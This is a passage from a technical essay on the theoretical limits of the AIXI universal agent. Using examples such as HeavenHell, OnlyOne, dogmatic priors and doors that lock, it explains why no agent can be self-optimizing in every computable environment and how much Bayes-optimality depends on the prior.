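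The class must also not be too large. One class that is too large has an environment for every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction of the next symbol. A wrong prediction does no lasting damage, so each of these environments is value-stable. But for every deterministic policy there is a sequence on which it predicts every symbol wrongly, so no deterministic policy is self-optimizing for the whole class. This class is uncountable. AIXI's class is small enough, because there are only countably many programs, but it still fails Ryabko and Hutter's condition because it contains environments with traps, like the yard.

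## Why no agent can do well in every computable environment

The yard and its mirror image are a problem for Hutter's argument because every first action is fatal in one of them. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), the report that introduced AIXI, describes an even simpler pair of environments with this property, which Hutter named HeavenHell in 2003. The proof takes only a few lines and applies to every agent, not just AIXI.

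### Two worlds and one choice

There are two actions, 0 and 1, and two environments, $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$. In $\mu_i$, an agent that starts with action $i$ goes to heaven, where every reward is 1. An agent that starts with the other action goes to hell, where every reward is 0. Nothing the agent does later makes any difference. In symbols, the reward at every step $k \ge 1$ is

$$r_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_1 = i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

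Both environments are deterministic Markov decision processes. Neither is ergodic, because there is no way out of heaven or hell.

An agent that knows $i$ takes action $i$ and earns $m$ points in $m$ steps. An agent that doesn't know $i$ and follows a deterministic policy must take the same first action in both worlds, because the history is empty before the first step. It earns $m$ points in the world whose index matches that action and 0 in the other. So for every deterministic policy, there is a world in which the agent gets 0 out of a possible $m$.

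Suppose instead that the agent randomizes and takes action 1 first with probability $p$. Its expected rewards are

$$V_{\mu_1}^\pi = pm \qquad\text{and}\qquad V_{\mu_0}^\pi = (1-p)m .$$

Its regret is $(1-p)m$ in $\mu_1$ and $pm$ in $\mu_0$. These add up to $m$, so at least one is $m/2$ or more. Choosing by a fair coin ($p = \tfrac12$) gives a regret of $m/2$ in both environments, and no policy has lower worst-case regret.

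We can also let $p$ depend on the lifetime $m$, as Hutter's theorem on average reward allows. A self-optimizing sequence of policies would then need $p$ to approach both 1, because of $\mu_1$, and 0, because of $\mu_0$. Discounting doesn't help either, because all the rewards in a run are equal, so the discounted value at the first step is $p$ in one world and $1-p$ in the other, whatever the weights are.

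The coin toss halves the worst-case *expected* loss, but each individual run still ends in heaven or in hell. Randomizing protects the agent from an opponent who knows its policy and picks the world accordingly, but if there is no such opponent, it is just another way of guessing.

The guarantee gets worse as the number of actions grows. Suppose there are $N$ actions and $N$ worlds, and in each world a different first action leads to heaven. The agent's probabilities for the $N$ actions sum to 1, so it takes at least one action with probability at most $1/N$. In the world where that action leads to heaven, the agent's expected score is at most $m/N$ points. With 1,000 actions, no agent can guarantee an expected score above 0.1 per cent of what the informed agent earns.

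The proof doesn't assume anything about how the agent chooses its first action, so it applies however intelligent the agent is, even if it has unlimited computation or can solve incomputable problems. Every agent starts with an empty history, which contains no evidence about $i$. The one bit of information it lacks arrives only after it has acted. More time increases the regret, which grows in proportion to $m$.

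The reward for the agent's first action reveals which world it is in, and from then on it can predict every percept perfectly. Hutter shows that the universal mixture's predictions converge to those of the true environment along the history that actually occurs, which he says gives hope that AIXI's actions could converge to those of the informed agent. He also notes that convergence of the predictions isn't enough. In HeavenHell, an extreme example, the predictions converge after a single step, but they are useless to an agent already in hell.

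### From two worlds to all computable ones

A policy that is self-optimizing for a class of environments is self-optimizing for every subset of that class. So if no policy is self-optimizing for both $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, no policy is self-optimizing for any class that contains them both.

The class of all computable environments contains both worlds. A program for $\mu_i$ only has to compare the first action with a stored bit and output the result forever, which takes a few lines of ordinary code. The universal prior therefore gives both worlds fairly high weights, so an agent that prefers simplicity can't ignore them. Adding environments to the class doesn't help, because a self-optimizing policy has to succeed in every one of them. Changing the weights doesn't help either, because Hutter's result that the Bayes policy is self-optimizing assumes that some self-optimizing policy exists.

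Suppose AIXI has two actions available and breaks ties by a fixed rule. Its first action is then determined, and one of these two very simple worlds sends it to hell for taking that action. A trivial policy that always takes the other action earns the full $m$ points in that world.

Suppose a mixture contains just these two worlds, with weights $w_0$ and $w_1$. Starting with action 1 has an expected reward of $w_1m$, and starting with action 0 has an expected reward of $w_0m$. The Bayes-optimal agent picks the action with the larger expected reward. With $w_1 = 0.51$ it takes action 1, exactly as it would with $w_1 = 0.99$, and in either case it earns nothing if the true world is $\mu_0$. But the agent's own estimate of its expected loss is $0.49m$ in the first case and $0.01m$ in the second.

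With equal weights, both actions have an expected reward of $m/2$, and the agent is indifferent between them. Leike points out that an agent may break such ties in any way, including at random. So a Bayesian with equal weights has no reason to prefer the coin toss to a fixed choice, even though the coin toss reduces the worst-case regret from $m$ to $m/2$.

If the weights come from program lengths, the agent's choice can depend on trivial features of the programming language. Suppose the shortest program for $\mu_1$ is one bit shorter than the shortest program for $\mu_0$. Then $\mu_1$ is twice as probable in the agent's mixture, and the agent takes action 1. In another language, the program for $\mu_0$ might be shorter. Hutter describes AIXI's dependence on the choice of universal computer as slight, because changing the computer changes program lengths by no more than a constant. A difference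 of a few bits adds only a few errors in prediction, but in HeavenHell a single bit can determine whether the agent gets $m$ points or none.

### Slow learning and impossible learning

A second example, OnlyOne, appears alongside HeavenHell and also defeats a natural hope about universal agents, but in a much milder way. There are $N$ actions, one of which always gives a reward of 1 while the others always give 0. Unlike in HeavenHell, the agent can keep trying after an error. It can only find the right action by trying the actions in some order, and for any fixed order there is an environment in which the right action comes last. In that environment the agent makes $N-1$ errors and none after that.

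Hutter includes only right actions that have no short description, which means that describing one takes about $\log_2 N$ bits. (Otherwise an agent could save time by trying the simple actions first.) There are still about $N$ of these, up to a constant factor. The environment is then about as complex as its right action, so $K(\mu) \approx \log_2 N$, and the number of errors in the worst case is roughly

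$$N - 1 \approx 2^{K(\mu)} .$$

No policy can avoid this. Trying the candidates in random order only reduces the expected number of errors to about half.

An agent can make far fewer errors when it predicts a computable sequence and sees each symbol after its guess. For a deterministic sequence, Hutter bounds the expected number of errors by $2\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$, or about 1.4 errors per bit of $K(\mu)$. If $K(\mu)$ is 20 bits, the bound is about 28 errors, while OnlyOne can require about a million. Hutter explains that an error in sequence prediction eliminates half of the programs. In OnlyOne, an error eliminates just one candidate.

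This is a serious limitation, because the agent may need about $10^{30}$ attempts to find the right action if that action takes 100 bits to describe. Hutter admits that the bound is vacuous for the lifetimes he cares about. But the total loss is finite and doesn't depend on the lifetime $m$, so the average reward approaches 1 as $m$ grows, and the agent is self-optimizing. The following table compares a deterministic agent in OnlyOne, with $N = 2^{20}$ (about 1.05 million) candidates, to one in HeavenHell.

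| Lifetime $m$ | Largest share of reward lost in OnlyOne | Largest share of reward lost in HeavenHell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100% | 100% |
| 10 million | about 10% | 100% |
| 1 billion | about 0.1% | 100% |

An agent can learn in OnlyOne, but only slowly, whereas in HeavenHell it can't learn in time to benefit. An unlucky agent earns nothing in the first million steps of either environment, so an observer couldn't use those rewards to tell the two apart. A theorem about limits doesn't help an agent with a short enough life, because for that agent slow learning is as bad as impossible learning.

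The difference is in how much reward the agent loses by making an error, not in how much it learns. An error in OnlyOne loses it 1 point. The single error in HeavenHell is as informative as an error can be, because it eliminates every wrong candidate at once, but the agent loses all of its future reward.

Hints also help in OnlyOne. Hutter observes that a bound like $2^{K(\mu)}$ becomes useful if the agent's early percepts contain most of the information about the environment, because only the remaining complexity then matters. Suppose the agent learns 17 of the 20 bits that identify the right action. Only 8 candidates are left, so it makes at most 7 more errors. The hint helps even if it comes after half a million errors. In HeavenHell, a one-bit hint would be enough, but the agent would need it before its first action.

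### Is the example contrived?

HeavenHell looks rather artificial. The agent must make its most important decision before it has seen anything, and that decision permanently makes the outcome either perfect or worthless. Real dangers tend to come with warnings. For example, people who have never fallen off a cliff have seen other things fall, and can infer the danger from that.

Most of these features are inessential. The outcomes don't have to be extreme. If the reward per step is 1 in the good outcome and 0.3 in the bad one, the same calculation gives a worst-case regret of at least $0.35m$. Heaven doesn't have to be permanent either. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a pair of environments in which the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step on which it takes the safe action, but falls into a state with no reward the first time it takes the other. The safe action differs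 between the two environments, so every algorithm has regret proportional to its lifetime in at least one of them.

The decision also doesn't have to come first, and it doesn't help if the agent can decline to make it. Suppose that an agent earns 0.5 per step from routine work, and that there is also a red button it can press at any time. In one world, pressing the button leads to a reward of 1 on every step from then on. In the other world, it leads to a reward of 0 forever. Until the agent presses the button, the two worlds produce identical percepts, so waiting teaches it nothing. If it presses at step $T$, its regret is

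$$\tfrac12(T-1)\ \text{ in the good world} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac12(m-T+1)\ \text{ in the bad one.}$$

The sum is $m/2$ for every $T$. If the agent never presses, it loses $m/2$ in the good world and nothing in the bad one, so the sum is also $m/2$. Any policy therefore has an expected regret of at least $m/4$ in one of the two worlds. An agent that always avoids the button is safe, but it may give up half of what it could earn. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) restates Hutter's example as the "Heaven or Hell" problem and describes the same dilemma, in which an unexplored action might lead to paradise or disaster, so the agent can neither neglect it nor risk it.

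During the routine work, the agent may learn to predict its rewards perfectly. This fits Leike's general result that a Bayesian agent learns the value of the policy it follows but not necessarily the value of actions it doesn't take. The failure therefore requires only an irreversible action that the agent has not tried and whose result it cannot predict from its evidence.

Whether the evidence predicts the result depends on which environments the agent is willing to rule out. Given any computable environment and any finite history, we can change what happens when the agent next takes an action it has never tried. The changed environment is still computable, because its program only has to contain the history and the new rule. So whatever evidence an agent has that the button is safe, some computable environment produces the same evidence and then punishes the agent for pressing it. The same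 is true of evidence that the button is dangerous.

These altered environments usually need longer programs. If the change adds 30 bits to the program, the altered environment's prior weight is about a billionth of the original's. A Bayesian agent that prefers simple explanations can therefore take a warning seriously rather than treat every new action as equally likely to turn out well or badly, much as the person at the cliff does. These weights affect what the agent should expect, but the impossibility result still holds because it concerns a guarantee for every environment in the class, however small its weight.

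The objection is right that HeavenHell doesn't show that sensible agents are helpless in the real world. But it doesn't show that an agent can do well in every computable environment, because assuming that real dangers come with reliable warnings excludes the environments where the warnings are misleading. Kosoy holds that the problem cannot be overcome without prior knowledge of this kind, but that this isn't such a strong assumption, since people already have the relevant knowledge for any task they can do.

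Some practical cases come close to the theoretical one. Kosoy mentions surgery and expensive machinery, such as a spacecraft, when a simulation can't capture everything that matters. Plaut and colleagues point out that a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. According to *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), falsely assuming ergodicity is worse than making many other false assumptions. Algorithms that assume Gaussian noise often do only slightly worse on real noise, but an algorithm that assumes every mistake is reversible may fail catastrophically when one isn't.

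### What Hutter's reply concedes

Hutter accepts that no universal model, including AIXI, can be self-optimizing in general. He argues, as he does for his relative theorems, that an agent isn't to blame where every policy fails. In the HeavenHell example, he says we shouldn't blame somebody too much for one wrong decision made with too little information.

This seems right as a judgment about the agent's reasoning. The agent in hell has overlooked nothing, and a critic with the same information could not have told it what to do. Hutter takes this as a reason for a more lenient standard, which counts the wrong turn as a single error and then judges the agent by how well it does from there.

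But the reply gives up the most natural meaning of "optimal". Hutter calls a model universal if it can solve any solvable problem and learn any learnable task. If we count HeavenHell as unsolvable, it doesn't refute the claim that AIXI is universal. However, no policy can solve both of HeavenHell's worlds, even though each is trivial to solve on its own by always taking the same action. So whether a problem is solvable depends on which other environments the agent has to be prepared for, and we have to specify those before we can apply the definition to AIXI.

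An agent can also be blameless without being safe. Before letting an agent control something irreplaceable, we would want to know how likely the agent is to destroy it, and it would be little comfort that any other agent with the same information might have done so too.

Finally, the reply applies only to losses that no policy could have avoided. A deterministic agent in HeavenHell risks losing all $m$ points, while a coin toss limits the expected loss to $m/2$ in both worlds. Part of the deterministic agent's worst-case regret was therefore avoidable. The ring from the earlier sections is a bigger problem, because an agent that considers only ergodic processes learns to do well in it. If AIXI did badly there because its mixture also contains worlds with traps, we could not say that the task was impossible, and would have to ask whether AIXI's prior was reasonable.

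## What Bayes-optimality guarantees and how much depends on the prior

AIXI keeps three guarantees when its environments may contain traps. It maximizes expected reward under its own prior, it is Pareto optimal, and it has a stronger property that Hutter calls balanced Pareto optimality. These guarantees hold for any Bayes mixture over any class of environments, but how useful they are depends on the prior.

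### Three guarantees that don't need ergodicity

By definition, AIXI maximizes expected reward under its prior, but this does not guarantee any particular reward in its actual environment. In HeavenHell with prior weights 0.51 and 0.49, an agent that takes the slightly favored action is Bayes-optimal even if it ends up in hell.

Pareto optimality compares policies one environment at a time: no rival may do at least as well in all of them and better in one. Hutter proves by contradiction that the Bayes-optimal policy $\pi_\xi$ has this property. Suppose there were such a rival $\tilde\pi$. All the weights are positive, so

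$$V_\xi^{\tilde\pi} = \sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^{\tilde\pi} \;>\; \sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^{\pi_\xi} = V_\xi^* .$$

The rival would then earn more in the mixture than the highest value any policy can reach there, which is impossible.

Hutter regards this as a necessary condition for optimality, and a weak one, because a policy can meet it while missing very good trades. A rival that earned far more in a thousand environments and slightly less in one would not count against it. Balanced Pareto optimality rules out such trades by requiring, for every rival $\tilde\pi$,

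$$\sum_\nu w_\nu\big(V_\nu^{\pi_\xi} - V_\nu^{\tilde\pi}\big) \;\ge\; 0 .$$

Bayes-optimality limits how much a rival policy can gain in one environment by doing worse in another. If the rival does worse only in environment $\lambda$, by $\Delta_\lambda$, it can gain at most $(w_\lambda/w_\eta)\,\Delta_\lambda$ in any other environment $\eta$. Under AIXI's weights, a rival that gives up 1 point in a 110-bit environment can gain at most about 0.001 points in a 100-bit environment, but up to 1,024 points in a 120-bit one. AIXI may therefore fall far short of the best achievable reward in complex environments.

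In HeavenHell, both first actions are Pareto optimal, since each is best in one of the worlds. With weights 0.51 and 0.49, only the action that is best in the more heavily weighted world is balanced Pareto optimal, because switching away from it gains a weighted $0.49m$ and loses $0.51m$. The sum in the definition equals $V_\xi^* - V_\xi^{\tilde\pi}$, so balanced Pareto optimality is the same as maximizing expected reward under the prior. Leike states this equivalence explicitly. That leaves two distinct guarantees, Pareto optimality and maximal expected reward under the prior, and AIXI has the second by definition.

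### Optimal by construction

Hutter suggests that a definition of optimality may be all we need. The traditional Bayesian treatment of bandit problems assumes that all values of each lever's payout probability are equally likely and maximizes the expected total reward. For geometrically discounted rewards, John Gittins found an exact solution. It gives each lever an index, calculated from that lever's record alone, and always pulls the lever with the highest index. Hutter notes that people widely regard this solution as optimal, although there are justified alternatives.

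His other comparison is Laplace's rule, which predicts the next toss of a coin of unknown bias. After $s$ heads in $n$ tosses, it gives heads a probability of $(s+1)/(n+2)$, so 7 heads in 10 tosses give 8/12. This too follows from a uniform prior, and Hutter calls it reasonable but more controversial. AIXI replaces the uniform prior with $2^{-K(\nu)}$, which he justifies by Occam's razor. On this view, theorems that compare AIXI with the informed agent measure how much harder the task becomes when the agent doesn't know the environment, and don't establish AIXI's optimality.

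The defence is coherent, but it depends entirely on the prior, and the analogy is weakest there. With Laplace's rule, a different smooth prior changes the early predictions, but its effect fades as data accumulate. A prior over the payout rates of independent levers gives no probability to one pull of a lever ruining all the others. AIXI's class contains environments like that, and AIXI may never collect the data that would correct its beliefs about them. In *Open Problems*, Hutter repeats the defence but concedes that the known optimality results are not strong enough to remove all doubts.

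### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Pareto optimality therefore doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that always takes the same action.

In the two-door example, one door always pays 1 and the other always pays 0. The policy "left forever" keeps opening the left door even if it pays 0. Another policy tries the left door once and switches if it pays 0. If the only candidate environments are the one where the left door pays 1 and the one where the right door does, the second policy does equally well in the first environment and better in the second, so "left forever" is not Pareto optimal.

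We can add a third environment in which the left door gives a reward of 0 on the first step. If the agent then opens the left door again, it gets 1 on every later step, and if it opens the right door, it gets 0 forever. "Left forever" earns $m-1$ points in this environment and the sensible rival earns none, so the rival no longer does at least as well as "left forever" in every environment.

Leike and Hutter call such environments "buddy environments", and their proof constructs one against any rival policy. If a rival does better than $\pi$ in some environment, the two policies must choose different actions at some first history $h$. The buddy environment replays the percepts in $h$, whatever the agent does. It then gives reward 1 forever if the agent's next action is the one $\pi$ takes at $h$, and 0 forever if not. If the policies first differ at step $k$, the rival loses all the remaining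 discount weight $\Gamma_k$. The environment is computable even if $\pi$ isn't, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action.

Leike later extended the proof to policies that randomize. The buddy environments are delayed versions of HeavenHell and need only finitely many hidden states, so Pareto optimality is also trivial in many classes much smaller than AIXI's.

### The dogmatic prior

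The only remaining guarantee is that AIXI maximizes expected reward under its prior. A universal prior, which gives every environment in AIXI's class a positive weight, can still lead to terrible behavior.

Suppose lever A always pays 0.3 and the agent has never pulled lever B. It considers two hypotheses. According to one, B is harmless and may pay anything up to 1. According to the other, which has weight 0.9, the first pull of B ends all reward forever. The value of each option, as an average reward per step, is then:

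| Hypothesis | Weight | Keep pulling A | Pull B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is harmless | 0.1 | 0.3 | at most 1 |
| The first pull of B ends all reward | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Expected value | | 0.3 | at most 0.1 |

The agent pulls A. Both hypotheses predicted the reward of 0.3 equally well, so the weights are still 0.9 and 0.1, and the agent faces the same choice on the next step. After a million pulls it has learned nothing about B. If B in fact always pays 1, the agent gives up 0.7 points per step forever, although a single pull of B would have ruled out the other hypothesis.

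Leike and Hutter turn this into a theorem about AIXI. Let $\pi$ be any computable deterministic policy, $\xi$ any universal mixture, and $\varepsilon$ any positive number. Then there is another universal mixture $\xi'$ with the following property: after every history $h$ that is consistent with $\pi$ and satisfies

$$V_\xi^\pi(h) > \varepsilon ,$$

the action $\pi(h)$ is the only optimal action under $\xi'$. A history is consistent with $\pi$ if the agent has always done what $\pi$ prescribes. The condition concerns the value that the original mixture $\xi$ expects from following $\pi$, so it can fail even when the true environment would reward $\pi$ well.

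To construct $\xi'$, they define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$ and gives reward 0 forever from the first deviation on. It belongs to AIXI's class because $\pi$ is computable. The new mixture is

$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

The weights in a universal prior may sum to less than 1, since only their ratios affect behavior. While the agent follows $\pi$, the two parts assign the same probabilities to percepts, so the relative weights of $\nu$ and $\xi$ stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Following $\pi$ has an expected value above $\varepsilon$. Deviating has value 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 1/9$, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, as in the lever example.

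Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior, because fear of hell makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary ideology $\pi$. The agent may deviate from $\pi$ only when it expects very little reward from obeying it. If lever A gave a reward of 0.05, for instance, pulling B could be worth the risk. But $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small. If the agent has a finite lifetime, there are only finitely many possible histories, so one $\varepsilon$ can be small enough for all of them. In that case, for every policy there is a universal prior under which AIXI follows that policy for its whole life.

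The same paper describes an "indifference prior" for an agent with a finite lifetime of $m$ steps and two actions. Its universal machine uses the first $m$ bits of every program as a key that determines whether to flip or keep each of the agent's actions before passing them on. All keys are equally probable, so the expected percepts don't depend on what the agent does. Every policy is therefore optimal, and AIXI's behavior depends only on how it breaks ties. This construction is more fragile than the dogmatic prior because it works only for the lifetime built into the machine.

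### What this means for intelligence scores

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure an agent's intelligence by its ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their score is the average value of a policy, weighted by the universal prior:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi = V_\xi^\pi .$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does the score. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as the upper bound of this measure by definition, which is correct if AIXI and the measure use the same prior.

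Hutter had earlier ranked policies by their expected reward under $\xi$ after every history. He firmly believed that this ordering captures the intuitive meaning of intelligence, and noted that proving it reliable would also prove AIXI universally optimal. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) still called the ordering "objective", but in 2015 Leike and Hutter called Legg-Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective".

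The first of their three reasons is that some versions of AIXI score almost as badly as possible. An agent that minimizes expected reward gets the lowest score. A computable policy can come arbitrarily close to this score by storing the minimizer's early actions in a table, since later rewards have little weight. With geometric discounting and $\gamma = 0.99$, 459 steps are enough to come within 0.01. A dogmatic prior can then make another version of AIXI follow this policy closely enough to get nearly the same score.

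We can also keep AIXI fixed and change the universal intelligence measure. If the measure gives weight 0.999 to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any policy that starts differently scores at least 0.999. A deterministic policy's score then depends almost entirely on its first action.

For every computable policy and every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a universal prior under which the policy scores within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum. This is true even of the policy of doing nothing, so a high score means little without a justification for the prior.

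### How AIXI can fail in an ergodic world

The levers are an ergodic process and pulling either one does no lasting harm, so the trap exists only in the agent's hypotheses. The same failure occurs in the ring from the first section, which is a process with several states. This example answers a question that Hutter's proof left open.

In the ring, the agent earns 1 for each step that ends in C, so it should move there and stay. Suppose its prior gives weight 0.1 to the true ring and 0.9 to an altered one, in which the first *stay* leads to reward 0 forever. The policy "always move" reaches C on every third step and earns an average of ⅓ in both rings. With discount weights $1/t^2$, the agent always expects more than 0.2 from moving and at most 0.1 from staying. It therefore keeps moving forever and earns a third of what it could by staying in C.

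This agent visits every state infinitely often but never tries one of the two actions. Its policy, "always move", is the one we used to show that the ring is ergodic. The weights $1/t^2$ satisfy Hutter's condition on discounting, so too short a horizon doesn't explain the failure.

Hutter's corollary doesn't cover this agent, because it requires every environment in the mixture to be ergodic, not only the true one, and the doctored ring isn't. Restricting the mixture to ergodic environments would protect the agent from imaginary traps, but the agent then couldn't take real ones into account.

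Leike and Hutter list other harmless problems in which a dogmatic AIXI fails. It can get stuck on any lever with a nonzero expected payout in a bandit problem, or in any loop with nonzero expected reward in a Markov decision process. When it has to predict a sequence of bits, it may follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than random guessing. An agent that looks only one step ahead avoids this failure. When it expects the guess the policy prescribes to be wrong, following the policy would earn it nothing on that step, so it risks nothing by deviating.

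### Why prediction is different

The choice of programming language matters much less for Solomonoff's method of prediction. If a translator between two languages is $c$ bits long, switching languages adds at most about $c$ bits to the complexity of any sequence. The method makes at most about 1.4 errors per bit of complexity, so the switch raises the guaranteed maximum by at most about $1.4c$ errors, however long the sequence continues. For a 1,000-bit translator, the increase is at most about 1,400 errors.

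The dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon = 1/9$ reduces the weight of the original hypotheses by about 4 bits. In prediction, this reduction would raise the error bound by about six errors, but in the lever example it makes the agent lose 0.7 points on every step, forever.

A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so a false hypothesis loses weight whenever it predicts worse than the truth. AIXI's predictions also become accurate, but only along the history that its own actions produce. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) describes one response to the prior's dependence on the choice of language, namely that different Solomonoff priors converge as the data increase. That response doesn't carry over to AIXI, because two agents with different priors may act differently and never see the same data.

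### Can a better prior or more data fix this?

One objection is that nobody would choose a dogmatic prior, and Leike and Hutter agree that the universal machines in their proofs are unnatural. Their theorem shows that bad universal priors exist, but not that an ordinary programming language produces one. Suppose that in some language it takes 50 extra bits to add the rule "the first pull of B ends all reward" to a description of the levers. The description with the rule then starts with about $10^{-15}$ times the weight of the one without it. Both predict the same results for A, so their relative weight doesn't change while the agent pulls A, and this particular possibility would hardly affect the agent.

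But to turn this reply into a guarantee, we would have to define which languages are natural. Leike and Hutter discuss an attempt by Markus Müller, who looked for a stable distribution over universal machines based on how likely they are to simulate one another, but no such distribution exists. *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011) lists formally identifying natural machines as an open problem.

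We could instead require short translators to and from some reference machine. This excludes the indifference prior for long lifetimes, since one of its translators needs $m$ bits. But it still allows a dogmatic prior for a simple policy such as "always pull A". By Leike and Hutter's count, one translator for a dogmatic prior needs only about $-\log_2\varepsilon$ bits, and the length of the other depends mainly on the complexity of $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$. We would also have to assume that the reference machine is reasonable, which is what we wanted to establish.

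Leike gives a subtler case for AIXI*tl*, a computable version of AIXI that only runs policies after proving a lower bound on their value. He constructs a universal machine that produces the same outputs as the reference machine, but in a way that the agent's proof system can't verify. One of the translators here has length zero, yet if the proof system is consistent, AIXI*tl* never finds a policy it is allowed to run. Even a perfectly natural language would not make AIXI optimal in every environment, since Laurent Orseau showed that under any universal prior, AIXI stops exploring too early in some computable environments.

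Another reply is to give the agent a long period of safe data before it has to act. Whether this helps depends on what the data contain. A record of someone pulling lever A a billion times is useless, because both hypotheses predict it equally well. If a teacher pulls B once and gets a reward, that refutes the hypothesis that B ends all reward. So the record has to include the actions the agent would otherwise avoid.

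Even then, a prior can include a threat that takes effect later. For example, the hypothesis that the first pull of B after step one billion ends all reward is consistent with any shorter record. For a fixed prior, the weights of all such dated threats have a finite sum, so the threats dated beyond the end of the record become negligible if the record is long enough. But the record may have to be longer than anyone could provide, because round numbers like $10^{100}$ have very short programs. A threat can also depend on an event instead of a date. No amount of teaching can refute a threat that takes effect when an observation indicates that the teacher has left.

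Letting the agent consult people while it acts doesn't fully remove the dependence on the prior either. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) studies a Bayesian agent that can hand control to mentors, and the paper's first theorem still depends on the prior weight of the true environment.

A committed Bayesian might reply that someone who is 90 per cent sure that pulling B ends all reward is right to leave it alone. This is a fair defence of the decision rule, but it makes AIXI's optimality relative to a set of beliefs, whereas Hutter originally claimed that AIXI was the most intelligent *unbiased* agent. Leike therefore treats AIXI as a relative theory of intelligence until someone finds new arguments for its optimality.

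The remaining option is to change the decision rule. Leike and Hutter trace the problem to a lack of exploration. A discounting agent has to start exploiting early, when its beliefs still come mostly from the prior, and may then never gather the data to correct them. Adding enough exploration can overcome this for any universal prior, but the agent then no longer maximizes expected reward under its own beliefs. In the lever example, it would have to pull B while 90 per cent sure that this will end all reward forever.

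## Optimality judged from where the agent already is

The more lenient standard that Hutter proposed in response to HeavenHell judges an agent from its own history. Let AIXI produce a history, and ask at each step what an agent that knew the true environment would do next *from that same history*. If the informed agent would act differently, AIXI has made one error. Write $D_n$ for the expected number of errors in the first $n$ steps. AIXI would deserve to be called asymptotically optimal, Hutter suggested, if

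$$\frac{D_n}{n} \to 0 .$$

In HeavenHell the agent makes at most one error, because all actions are equally good after the first step.

Hutter claimed that AIXI can learn every problem "of relevance" in this sense. He added the qualifier because he wasn't sure whether some strange environments were exceptions, but he thought a proof might be feasible. He also saw the main obstacle, which is that AIXI's predictions may become accurate only for the actions it takes. He called an environment *uniform* if this accuracy carries over to the actions it doesn't take, and said the claim can be shown for uniform environments when the horizon is bounded. But he conceded that some relevant environments are not uniform.

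The claim is false for AIXI, and it fails in environments that are not particularly strange. Other agents meet the new standard because they keep exploring after AIXI would have stopped.

### Three versions of the standard

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined a strong and a weak version of asymptotic optimality. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, also used a version "in mean". All of them concern the gap

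$$\delta_t = V_\mu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t}),$$

where $h_{<t}$ is a history that the policy $\pi$ has itself produced in the true environment $\mu$. The values are discounted, as in the earlier sections. A policy is asymptotically optimal for a class if the gap vanishes in every environment of the class, in one of these senses:

| Version | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Strong | $\delta_t \to 0$ with probability 1 |
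| Weak | $\frac1n(\delta_1 + \dots + \delta_n) \to 0$ with probability 1 |
| In mean | $\mathbb{E}_\mu^\pi[\delta_t] \to 0$ |

Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 1, another always gives 0, and the agent pulls the bad lever only on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It makes only 20 mistakes in the first million steps, so the average gap between its value and the optimum goes to zero and the agent is weakly optimal. But under geometric discounting, its value just before each mistake is at least $1-\gamma$ below the optimum, however late the mistake comes. The agent is therefore neither strongly optimal nor optimal in mean.

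Suppose the agent pulls the bad lever at random, with probability $1/t$ on step $t$. It makes about 14 mistakes in the first million steps and never stops making them. Yet it is strongly optimal under geometric discounting, because a policy's value averages over its own future random choices, and the chance of a mistake in the near future goes to zero. If instead each mistake took two steps and the agent always took the second after the first, then midway through each mistake the gap between its value and the optimal value would have a fixed size. The agent would still be optimal in mean, since these moments become rare, but it would no longer be strongly optimal.

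Strong optimality implies the other two versions. Neither of the others implies the other.

### Two doors that lock

In an invented example, an agent stands in a hall and receives a reward of 0.6 for each step it waits there. A red door and a blue door lead out, and each locks behind anyone who goes through. The reward is 1 per step behind one door and 0 per step behind the other, and nothing the agent can observe in the hall shows which is which.

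A Bayes-optimal agent that gives each possibility a weight of ½ expects 0.5 per step from opening either door, so it waits. It learns nothing by waiting, so it faces the same choice on the next step. An informed agent in the same hall could still open the good door and earn 1 per step forever.

| Policy | Expected reward per step, with equal weights | Gap $\delta_t$ from step 2 on |
|---|---|---|
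| Wait forever | 0.6 | 0.4 in both worlds |
| Open a random door on step 1 | 0.5 | 0 in both worlds |

The agent that opens a random door is strongly asymptotically optimal in both worlds. Half the time it ends up where every reward is 0, but the best possible value from there is also 0, so its gap is 0. The Bayes agent earns more on average and never risks losing everything, but its gap stays at 0.4 forever, and by Hutter's original count it makes an error on every step.

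In this example, an asymptotically optimal agent has to take the gamble. While the agent is in the hall, any policy's values in the two worlds add up to at most 1.2, and waiting achieves this maximum. The informed optimum is 1 in each world, so the gaps add up to at least 0.8 and at least one gap is 0.4 or more. An agent whose gap goes to zero in both worlds must therefore eventually leave the hall, and in at least one of the worlds it picks the wrong door with probability at least ½.

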